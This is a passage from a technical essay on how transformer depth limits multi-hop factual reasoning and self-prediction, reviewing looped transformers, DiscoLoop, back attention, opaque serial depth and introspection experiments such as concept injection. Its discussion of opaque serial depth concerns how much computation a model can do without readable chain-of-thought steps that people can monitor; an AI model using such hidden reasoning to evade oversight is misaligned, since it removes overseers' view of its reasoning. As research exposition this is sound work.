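In the same paper's experiments, Yao and colleagues trained the 12-layer GPT-2 architecture from scratch on facts about invented people, such as who instructs or advises whom, and on multi-hop questions about them. The larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, and the smaller one has 250 people and 10 relations. The table gives the smallest number of training questions they tried that led to more than 80% accuracy on new questions.

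| Hops | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 80,000 |

With enough training data, the model answered new four-hop questions almost perfectly, so four hops are possible in 12 layers. But each additional hop required four to ten times as much data. On the larger dataset, accuracy was still only 6.3% after training on a million four-hop questions.

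The number of possible questions grows even faster. The larger dataset allows 40,000 two-hop questions, of which the model needed half, and 16 million four-hop questions, of which it needed an eighth. To find out what makes the longer chains hard, the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops of the four-hop questions. The model then learned the task from 20,000 examples. It still had to combine four facts, so most of the extra data was needed because of the number of ways to combine relations.

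Teaching short chains first reduced the amount of training data needed. After training on two-hop and then three-hop questions, the model needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing all the questions together from the start helped much less. Larger networks didn't solve the problem. Versions of GPT-2 with more layers and parameters still needed 80,000 four-hop questions on the smaller dataset.

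To measure the effect of depth, Yao and colleagues trained shallower networks on amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers. These are the accuracies on the smaller dataset:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To exceed 90% accuracy, the networks needed three layers for two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops. Patching experiments on a 12-layer model support this pattern. Replacing the hidden state with one for a different first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1. For the second bridge, the effect was mainly in layers 2 and 3, and for later bridges it was in higher layers.

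Every name in these experiments is a single token, and the smaller dataset contains only 2,500 facts, so models trained on ordinary text probably need more than one layer per hop. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, a single lookup typically finishes around layer 5. At five layers per hop, the model's 32 layers would fit six hops, and only if the model also stored the facts for later hops in late enough layers. This estimate is rough, but it is much closer to the observed failures than anything the theorems provide.

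### Measuring the depth of real models

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models, because a layer in one design may do more sequential work than a layer in another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read, such as a written token.

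To calculate it, they break the network down into operations on at most two numbers and count the longest path through them. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Redwood Research allows more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. Its bound for the same 1-billion-parameter model is only 1,954, so the numbers are comparable only if they follow the same rules. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per hidden state and a text of S tokens, Redwood gives this approximation, with logarithms rounded up:

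depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A model with 100 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, reading a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 steps. Doubling the number of layers doubles this figure, but doubling the length of the text adds only 100 steps, so filler tokens hardly affect it.

Each layer accounts for 86 of these 8,600 steps, and most of those just add up numbers in matrix multiplications, so the steps can't be counted as hops. The measure can also count steps that have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because every layer repeatedly rescales a set of only 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 steps across the network. Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition of depth.

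The measure is more useful for tracking change. Redwood found that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Redwood expects depth to double only every three to four years. The number of hops models can manage has grown faster than that, so added depth is very unlikely to explain all of the increase.

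The contribution of depth is harder to judge for GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 allows for up to a twofold difference in depth, and Redwood notes that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, and depth might have contributed more to its longer chains than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests.

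Some designs would increase depth much more. Meta's COCONUT feeds the model's final hidden state back into the bottom layer in place of a token. A thousand such steps in a row would multiply the depth by a thousand, because no readable token interrupts them. Repeating the layers a few times before each token multiplies the depth only by the number of repeats. But if the repeats also share their stored keys and values, lower layers can read what higher layers computed at earlier tokens, so the depth grows with every token.

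### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, sends the output of its top layer back to the bottom one and runs the same layers again before it chooses a token. If f stands for the whole block of layers and h(r) for the hidden states after r loops, then:

h(r+1) = f(h(r))

Back-patching copies a single state by hand, whereas a loop feeds the states at all positions back through the same layers, and the model learns to use them during training. As in recurrent-style training, the second hop can use the same weights as the first, so the model needs to store each fact only once.

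Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on data of the same kind and size as Wang and colleagues had used, again keeping 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training questions. Their four-layer model never learned to combine these held-out facts with each other when it ran its layers only once, and an ordinary eight-layer model also failed. Running the four layers twice worked, though accuracy levelled off only after about 7,000 passes through the training data. Running them four times reduced this to about 2,000 passes.

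The researchers then trained looped models on longer chains in a smaller world of 200 entities, adding a hop whenever a model reached 95% accuracy. A model that ran its four layers eight times learned chains of up to 16 hops, which works out to 32 layers in total, or two per hop. When it ran more loops in testing than in training, it handled up to 24 hops.

A model trained with a varying number of loops took 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops. Once it had learned to apply one lookup after another, it needed few additional steps to learn chains of up to 19.

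Extra loops at test time helped only models trained with more than four loops. Beyond a certain point, more loops made answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking. As the loops continue, the right answer's margin over its strongest competitor rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is lower for longer chains, which leaves less room for error. A rule that stops looping once the output is stable and confident saves computation, but very long chains still fail.

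The tests of long chains used facts that also appeared in multi-hop training questions, while the test with facts held out of those questions used only two hops. Success on both doesn't show that a looped model could follow a long chain of facts that appeared in training only individually.

### When a loop returns the wrong form

A loop solves the storage problem, but the bridge may still come back in a form that the early layers can't use. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *DiscoLoop*. They created two non-overlapping sets of 500 entities. The training data included single facts about both sets, but it included two-hop questions, 10,000 of them, about only one.

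A plain looped model, which ran its layers twice, got 71.1% of new two-hop questions right on the first set but only 8.3% on the second. After the first loop, the model could already recall each individual fact, and it assigned the right bridge a probability of almost 1 in both sets. So on the second set, the second loop usually failed even though it had the bridge and the weights that store the second fact.

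The hidden state that held the bridge was quite different from the vector that enters the bottom layer when the model reads the bridge's name. The cosine similarity between them was 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. Fu and colleagues therefore changed the state between the two loops, without any further training:

h → (1 − α)h + αe

Here e is the input vector for the token to which the model assigns the highest probability at that point, rescaled to a standard size. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, it approached 100% on both sets. This is some of the clearest evidence that form alone can block the second hop, because the experiment changed neither the stored facts nor the number of layers.

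The plain loop did much better in the study by Kohli and colleagues, probably because their test was easier. Their held-out facts involved entities that also appeared in other, practised facts, so the model had often used those entities as bridges. Fu and colleagues' second set contained no such entities. Fu and colleagues' model also saw only two training questions per fact in the first set, compared with about seven in the study by Kohli and colleagues.

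DiscoLoop builds the repair into the network. After each loop, it converts the hidden state at every position into probabilities for all tokens, averages the tokens' input vectors using those probabilities as weights, and adds the result to the hidden state. The next loop therefore receives both the original state and something close to the bridge's name. DiscoLoop answered nearly all questions on both sets. With the facts written as English sentences, it reached about 95% on the second set, where the plain loop still mostly failed. On three-hop questions, it also generalised substantially to the second set, while the plain loop failed completely.

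DiscoLoop helped only slightly in ordinary language modelling. Fu and colleagues trained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. The average score on seven common benchmarks was 49.3 with the plain loop and 50.5 with DiscoLoop. None of these benchmarks specifically measures whether a model can combine stored facts, so we don't know whether the result on invented facts carries over to real ones.

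The signal DiscoLoop feeds back somewhat resembles a written word, but people can't read it as they would a chain of thought. Redwood doesn't count a blend of token vectors as readable text, because the model never saw such blends in pretraining.

### Letting low layers read high ones

*Back Attention* bases its backward connection on an analysis of prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The hidden state at "mother" is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", so its upper layers raise the probability of outputting "Maria", the mother's name. If the last position reads that state late in the network, its output shifts strongly towards "Maria", and few layers remain to find her husband, Leopold.

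In 568 questions of this kind, where all three entities are people, LLaMA 2 7B gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and stopped at the bridge 42.4% of the time. When it stopped at the bridge, the last position drew heavily on "mother" around layer 28 of 32. The layers above still did part of the second lookup, but they strengthened "Leopold" less than the copied information strengthened "Maria". This supports the idea that the bridge arrives too late, but the model also fails partly because the signal for the bridge is stronger than the signal for the answer.

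In the main tests, the researchers added the connection to trained models and let layer 6 read the hidden states of layer 6 and every layer above it before the second run. In the Mozart example, after the connection was trained, the last position read mainly from layers 27 to 30 at "mother". With the trained connection, accuracy on two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in LLaMA 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B.

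The lower figures appear to come from the original models, without any training on these tasks, so some of the gain may be due to fine-tuning alone. Even with the connection, every model got more than half of the two-hop questions wrong.

A test on small networks trained from scratch avoids the problem with fine-tuning. The networks learned to add two or three numbers below 100. A one-layer network reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer network reached 92.5%, and a one-layer network with back attention reached 93.8% while using 57% of the two-layer network's parameters. But back attention makes the single layer run twice. Without a comparison to a network that simply loops its layer, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the new connection and how much from the second run.

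### Changing the training data instead

Venuto and Venuto (October 2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary transformer to combine facts it had seen only on their own, without feeding anything back. They trained an eight-layer network similar to GPT-2 on facts about 200 invented entities. As in the study by Kohli and colleagues, they left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions.

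Their change concerns where a fact appears in the input. A single fact normally starts with its entity, followed by the relation. In a two-hop question, the bridge forms at the second position and its relation comes third. The researchers therefore added another copy of every single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front:

- usual format: Lennon, spouse → Ono
- added format: placeholder, Lennon, spouse → Ono
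- two-hop question: Imagine, performer, spouse → Ono

In the added format, "Lennon" and "spouse" occupy the positions where the model must use them in the two-hop question. Accuracy on two-hop questions about the held-out facts had been close to zero but reached 100% after long training. An ordinary network without loops can therefore learn to combine such facts, so shared weights, as in looped models and recurrent-style training, are not the only way to achieve this.

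The new format worked only under certain conditions. When the researchers used it for the held-out facts but not the others, the model failed on the held-out ones. When they used it for only some of the held-out facts, the model succeeded only partly. Without any two-hop questions in training, the model couldn't combine facts at all. The researchers suggest that the shared format links the held-out facts to those the model was trained to combine.

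On a larger set of 2,000 entities, accuracy on held-out facts rose much later and had not reached 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that more training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to check. They measured only accuracy. Patching could show whether the model now keeps a second copy of each fact in its upper layers or has changed the form of the bridge. Their method would be hard to apply to ordinary text, where the entity and relation of a second hop have no fixed position.

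## Predicting one's own answer as a two-hop task

A question about a model's own behaviour can have the same structure as a question about Lennon's spouse. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) put a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" inside a hypothetical question and asked the model for the second character of the response it would have given. To answer immediately, the model apparently has to work out that it would have written "Fuji", and then that the second character is "u". The bridge, "Fuji", appears in neither the question nor the answer.

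The researchers tested whether models can introspect, meaning give self-reports that depend on the internal state they describe and not only on training data or visible text. They speculate that models pass the tests by self-simulation, computing the response internally and then computing a property of it. Their experiments compare outputs and don't examine hidden states.

### From "Mount" to "u"

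Suppose a 12-layer model reads the question. At the position of "Mount", it can work out the next word, as it would if the sentence stood alone. Suppose "Fuji" forms there at layer 7. Attention in layer 8 can copy it to the last position, where the model has to produce the second character. If layer 9 stores the spelling of "Fuji", it adds "u", and three layers remain to turn that into an output. The spelling step is a lookup because the model receives tokens, not letters, and has to recall which letters a token contains.

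Both obstacles from the factual questions could arise here. In normal use, "Fuji" can emerge as late as layer 11 without harm, because the model only has to output it next. In the hypothetical question, that would leave one layer for the spelling. The bridge could also be in the wrong form. The state at "Mount" is suited to outputting "Fuji", but the model may have learned to spell the name from text that contains it.

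Binder and colleagues ruled out chain of thought because a model that may first write "Lion" can easily read off the second letter.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

The researchers used 12 datasets, with tasks such as continuing a list of animals, completing a sentence from Wikipedia or answering a multiple-choice question. They asked the model to predict a property of its own answer, such as whether a number would be even or odd, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The correct prediction was whatever matched the model's behavior when they ran it on the original prompt in a separate context. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples from six of the datasets and tested it on the other six.

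Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised their accuracy, but they could have learned general patterns in their own behaviour from the examples. The researchers therefore also trained a second model to predict the first one, using the same number and mix of examples, a method they call cross-prediction. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, neither model should be consistently better at predicting the first.

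| Model being predicted | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Another trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Llama 70B predicted itself about 17 points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. Extra data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-4o also wasn't simply confused by questions about what "you" would do. When the researchers reworded them to ask about another model, its accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was just 0.8 points.

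The trained models also gave sensible probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect prediction of the second character would then be:

P("a") = P("cat") + P("bat") = 60% + 10% = 70%

On a held-out task of this kind, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour. The error was still 21.3 for another model trained to predict Llama. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so the rest of the distribution must have come from somewhere else. Binder and colleagues suggest that Llama simulates several possible responses rather than one. If so, the bridge between the two hops would be a weighted set of words.

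### Predictions after a change in behaviour

If a model predicts its response by computing it afresh each time, its predictions should change when its behaviour does. To test this, the researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the new data. This also changed how it answered other prompts. On held-out prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

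The results for single properties are more informative than the average:

| Property | Matches new behaviour | Matches old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical stance | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Whether the answer is among certain options | 66.4% | 33.6% |
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% |
| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% |

The questions in the first two rows have only two possible answers, so each row adds up to 100% and a model guessing at random would match the new behaviour half the time. The other rows are more informative about the second hop. There are far more possible first words than letters, so the first word should be harder to guess, yet the model predicted it better. Extracting a letter from the simulated response therefore seems to reduce accuracy. A shortage of layers could explain this, but so could the difficulty of spelling words that the model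 handles as tokens.

### What a limit on depth would predict

If self-simulation has to fit into one pass, models should do worse on properties that take more steps to compute, and worse still on long responses. When a model writes a response, each token starts a new pass, so the token in position n can depend on a chain of up to

n × L layers

where L is the number of layers in the network. If the main character's name is the thirtieth token of a story, an 80-layer model may have used a chain of up to 2,400 layers to reach it. A model predicting the name in a single pass has 80. It can't reproduce the whole computation unless most of those steps were unnecessary.

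The failures Binder and colleagues report largely fit this prediction. Trained models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, and they also had trouble with reviews and the length of their responses. Even for the third word of a response, GPT-4o did no better than guessing the most common answer. In the discussion of the forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers says current models may be unable to simulate themselves and then do sophisticated reasoning in one pass. GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own response fairly well but struggled to extract a property from it. This looks like the compositionality gap, provided GPT-3.5 can extract the property when the response is in the prompt.

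But there are several other explanations. The study counts a model as failing if it does no better than always guessing the most common answer. If a model writes mostly positive reviews, that guess will be right so often that even a model with some insight may not beat it. OpenAI's models also don't always give the same response, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and a small difference early in a story can lead to a different hero. The researchers sampled repeatedly to allow for this, but the randomness still limits how accurate any prediction can be.

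The model may also not have chosen the name yet. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B stores the topic of its answer at the positions of the user's question, before it starts answering. The researchers replaced the stored keys and values at those positions with ones from another prompt. In all eight subject areas they tested, this could make the model report that someone else had written the start of its answer. A question about the topic of a long answer might therefore need only one further step. But if the model doesn't choose a character's name until it reaches that point in the story, extra depth after the question wouldn't help, because no name is stored yet.

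The failure on reviews is harder to explain by limited depth. As a commenter on the forum post points out, a model that knows it dislikes violent films could predict that its review of one would be negative without simulating the review. Models that fail here seem to lack such self-knowledge, or at least not to use it.

A cleaner test would keep the response to one word and increase the number of steps applied to it. Brauer and colleagues tested something close to the first of these steps when they asked for a letter in the answer to another question. Filler tokens helped on that task, so the number of layers was not the only obstacle.

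### Is the question really about the model?

The same commenter argued that fine-tuning may just teach models to ignore the hypothetical wording. "What would be the third letter of your response if someone asked you for the next country?" would become "What is the third letter of the next country?" A model could answer this by ordinary multi-step reasoning, without introspection. The researchers agree that the words "if you were asked" don't matter much, but reply that the model still has to compute a property of its answer. They consider it stronger evidence that another model can't learn to give the same answers.

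This objection matters for whether the result counts as introspection, but much less for how much depth the task requires, because the model has to find the country and then the letter on either reading.

Another objection is that similarity could explain a model's advantage in predicting itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models on grammar and word prediction, without any self-prediction training. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predict other models better when they resemble them, and they predict themselves no better than this resemblance would explain. GPT-4o and Llama 70B differ in many ways, so comparing them can't rule out this explanation. A better test would compare Llama with a near-copy that had been trained slightly differently.

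Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models trained to predict their own tendency to agree with people became much better at it, but the training also shifted the tendency. Some of the gain could therefore come from the behaviour becoming easier to predict. Binder and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by training the rival model on the first model's behaviour after the first model had been fine-tuned. They also repeated the comparison on prompts chosen so that responses were about equally varied before and after training, and the first model's advantage remained.

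Not every study finds that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

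By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's written explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model, even a stronger model. But an explanation takes many tokens to write, so this advantage is little evidence of what a model can do in a single pass.

### When the input is enough

A self-report can also be accurate because the prompt's wording reveals the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines two kinds of experiment in which models seemed to report on their hidden states. In the first, other researchers divided sentences into two groups according to the hidden states the sentences produced in a model. They then showed the model some sentences labelled by group and asked it to label new ones, which it did better than chance.

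Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to do the same task using only the vectors that enter the bottom layer. These vectors contain the words of the sentence but nothing the network has computed from them. The probe did at least as well as the model. When the researchers derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell to about that of always choosing the more common label.

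In the second kind of experiment, a model had to rate, on three levels, how strongly its hidden states favoured a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, and how strongly they favoured a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the learned fact and 54% for the false claim. A probe that received only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%.

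The words alone can explain the models' accuracy in these experiments. This is a shortcut, much like going from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono without passing through Lennon. Singh and colleagues didn't repeat the test on the data from *Looking Inward*. Similar clues may explain some of the 49% that GPT-4o got right there, since the wording of a business question may suggest which option a model will choose. They explain the gap between models less well, because the rival model read the same words.

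Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model information that an outside observer can't get from the prompt. They don't count it as introspection in a strong sense, because the model doesn't need to represent its own processing. It computes "Fuji" as it always would and then finds a letter in it. They apply the same standard to reports of concepts that researchers inject into the hidden states.

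### Reporting a tendency without simulating it

Some self-reports would be very hard to produce by simulation. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100 and chose the option with the higher score:

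score = Σ (weight of attribute × value of attribute)

The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. They still learned the weights well, since the weights they used in later choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

The researchers then asked the models, in new contexts, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models' answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Training the models on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

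Simulating a single choice would reveal only which condo the character would choose. To estimate the weights from choices, the researchers needed 50 new choices per character and a regression, and it seems unlikely that a model could do anything similar in one pass. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning on the choices also taught the model facts about them, such as that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, which it could report with one lookup. The model might also read the weights from the computation behind a choice, since the prompt asked it to imagine making one. Plunkett and colleagues leave open which of these happens.

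Stored self-knowledge and self-simulation should fail on different questions. A stored fact about a model's taste in stories is as easy to report for a long story as for a short one, but it can't supply the second letter of the model's response to a new sentence. With self-simulation, the letter should be easier to predict and the long story harder.

Training a model on new behaviour can evidently also update what it reports about itself. The models in the condo experiment trained only on choices, and their reports changed as well. A simulation would update by itself when behaviour changes, but GPT-4o's 76% on ethical stance after such a change could therefore also come from a stored tendency. Its first-word predictions are better evidence for simulation, because the first word depends on the particular prompt.

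### Looking for the simulated answer

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that training models to predict themselves may produce evidence of a "mysterious" ability without revealing the causal steps behind it. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt to find those steps, testing models without any self-prediction training. In one task, a model had to predict one of the first ten words of its response. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%, higher than might be expected under a strict depth limit. But the scores combine all ten positions, and many words are easy to guess from the prompt.

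In another task, models predicted which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning in writing. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers conclude that it has access to the outcome of long reasoning before doing it, which would be hard to explain as a simulation of all that reasoning in one pass.

Another explanation is that asking for a prediction may simply make the model less confident. The mismatch was measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises confident errors, so lower confidence alone could reduce it. Suppose that after reasoning the model chooses A 60% of the time. An immediate answer that gives A a probability of 99% has a divergence of 1.18, while a prediction of 50% has a divergence of only 0.02, although it contains no information about the dilemma.

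The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. In the example they show, the logit lens gave similar readings for the two prompts until layer 60, where the prediction and the immediate answer diverged. Attention at that layer was more spread out when the model was predicting itself. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the prediction and the immediate answer. This shows that the wording of the question affects the answer through attention in a late layer, but not that the model computes a response and then looks up a property of it. A difference that appears four layers before the end would leave few layers for that second step.

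If the model answers by simulating itself, "Fuji" should be decodable in the middle layers when the model gets the question about the second character, and replacing it there with "Everest" should change the answer from "u" to "v". Researchers could test this the way they tested the spider and the ant. The best prompts would be ones that Llama 70B and GPT-4o complete differently, because the word in Llama's hidden states should then be Llama's own answer rather than just the one most models would give.

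## Whether reports on current internal states meet the same depth limit

To predict its own answer, a model first has to compute that answer. A report on a current state, such as a concept active in the middle layers, starts from something the network has already computed. But the model still has to identify the state and put it into words, and in a single pass it has only the remaining layers to do both.

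### A budget of layers

The argument for a depth limit on such reports has four premises:

1. The state forms at some layer s.
2. The model needs m more layers to recognise it, for example to register that a concept is active although nothing in the text calls for it. These layers have to lie above s, because information only moves upwards within a pass.
3. The model needs another r layers to turn this recognition into the first word of a report.
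4. The network has only L layers.

A report in the same pass is therefore possible only if:

s + m + r ≤ L

Suppose that in a 12-layer model, recognising a state takes three layers and finding the word for it takes another three. The model then has enough layers to report a state that forms at layer 5, since 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. If the state forms at layer 8, the model would need 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 layers. The state can still influence the next word through the four remaining layers, but these are too few for the model to both recognise and report it in the same forward pass.

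This is an inference from the architecture, with invented values for m and r. Real states build up over several layers, and recognition may begin before a state is complete, so the boundary won't be this sharp.

Some reports also need no recognition. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives an example in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. If we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love", it may begin with "I am thinking about" because of the question, then say "love" because of the push. The sentence is true, but the model had no representation of its own state until the last word, so m is zero in the budget.

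Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in this state, not just translate the state into a word. The depth argument applies mainly to reports that meet this last criterion, which is also the hardest to test.

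The number of layers available for a report depends on where the state forms. If it forms at layer 5 of the current token, the pass that chooses the next word has layers 6 to 12 for the whole report. If it formed at layer 5 of an earlier token, layers 6 to 12 can use it at every later token too. But if it forms at layer 11, only layer 12 can use it, whichever token it belongs to. The model then has to write a word that the state influences and infer the state from that word. A report made this way would fail Lindsey's third criterion.

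### What stored states add

One reply to this argument is that a model keeps a detailed record of its earlier processing. Later tokens can attend to the stored keys and values of earlier ones, which carry far more information than the text does. The forum post *Latent introspection and other open source introspection* credits a writer called Janus with an account of this information flow, and presents that account as a correction of common misconceptions.

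The reply is right that a model isn't limited to reading its own words. If a question comes a hundred tokens after an internal state formed, the model can still use that state to answer. Each new token also gets its own pass through the layers, and the model can use the state again on each pass.

Repeated access helps most if the model writes something in between. Suppose a state forms at layer 5 of a 12-layer model. Detecting that something unusual is present takes three layers, naming it takes three more, and finding the word to write takes two. Doing all of this in one pass would take 5 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 13 layers, one more than the model has. But the model can first detect the state and write "Yes", which takes 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 layers. The next pass receives that word at the first layer, so the model can skip detection and go straight from reading the stored state to naming it, which also takes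 10 layers.

The reply doesn't change the fact that a state from layer s can be read only above layer s. Information at layer 3 can reach layer 7 two tokens later by ten different routes, depending on the layers in which attention moves it forward. The number of routes becomes enormous over longer distances, but every route climbs the same number of layers. Gurnee and colleagues make the same qualification when they describe what attention can retrieve from earlier tokens.

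The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss this restriction in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on that work. In their theory of consciousness, the brain makes a piece of information available to many specialised processes at once, and loops between brain regions keep it active. They consider transformers' lack of such loops a key difference from brains.

They also name two partial substitutes. Successive layers can do serial work, as in step-by-step mental arithmetic, and successive tokens form a loop for as long as the model keeps writing. Gurnee and colleagues add that a network without loops can do anything a looped one can, up to as many steps as it has layers. The depth limit still applies to both substitutes, because the number of layers is fixed and the loop through tokens passes through text.

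### Reporting an injected concept

It is hard to check a report on a natural state, because we rarely know what state the model was in. Lindsey therefore creates the state, using a method called concept injection:

1. Record a hidden state while the model reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
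3. Add the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

A response counts as a success only if the model reports detecting a thought before it mentions the concept, and then identifies the concept correctly. The order matters because the model could otherwise have read the concept in its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

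The model succeeded most often when the injection was about two-thirds of the way up the network. After injections in later layers, it sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or reported one only afterwards. In one case it denied detecting a thought and began to describe its normal state, but then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence. It called this odd and correctly reported the injection.

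The budget predicts this for a state in the last layers. The injection can still push a word into the output, but too few layers remain for the model to recognise where the push came from. Once the word is in the text, the next pass can process it starting at the first layer.

But the budget explains only the decline after the peak. An injection in a lower layer leaves more layers after it, so success should be at least as frequent there, but it was less frequent. The vectors also differ between layers, because the researchers computed each one at the layer where they injected it. A vector from a late layer may represent only a tendency to say a word, in which case there is no thought to detect.

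In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually answered that the word was an accident. If they had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the replaced answer didn't have this effect.

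The model therefore uses earlier hidden states when it judges what it meant to say, as proposed in the stored-states reply. Injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway up, and the best layer for detection had no effect on this task. Comparing an earlier intention with a word in the text may take more steps than detection, which would favour an earlier layer. Lindsey takes the difference as a sign that the two tasks use different mechanisms, and that would explain the difference equally well.

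### Reading a state after it has gone

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model can report on stored states. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. While the model processed the first turn of a conversation, they injected a concept into layers 21 to 42. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether one had taken place. The text of the first turn was the same with and without the injection, so only the stored keys and values could reveal the injection.

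The model usually answered "no". But when the researchers applied the logit lens to the position where the answer begins, they found that the middle-to-late layers distinguished the two cases. The probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48, came close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

These figures give a rough estimate of m. Layer 48 is 6 layers above the last injected layer and 27 above the first, so recognition took between 6 and 27 layers. The signal then took about 10 more layers to peak. If a state formed only at layer 55, few layers would remain for the same process.

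However, the signal formed in time and then weakened just before the output, so a lack of layers to detect the injection doesn't explain why the model failed to report it.

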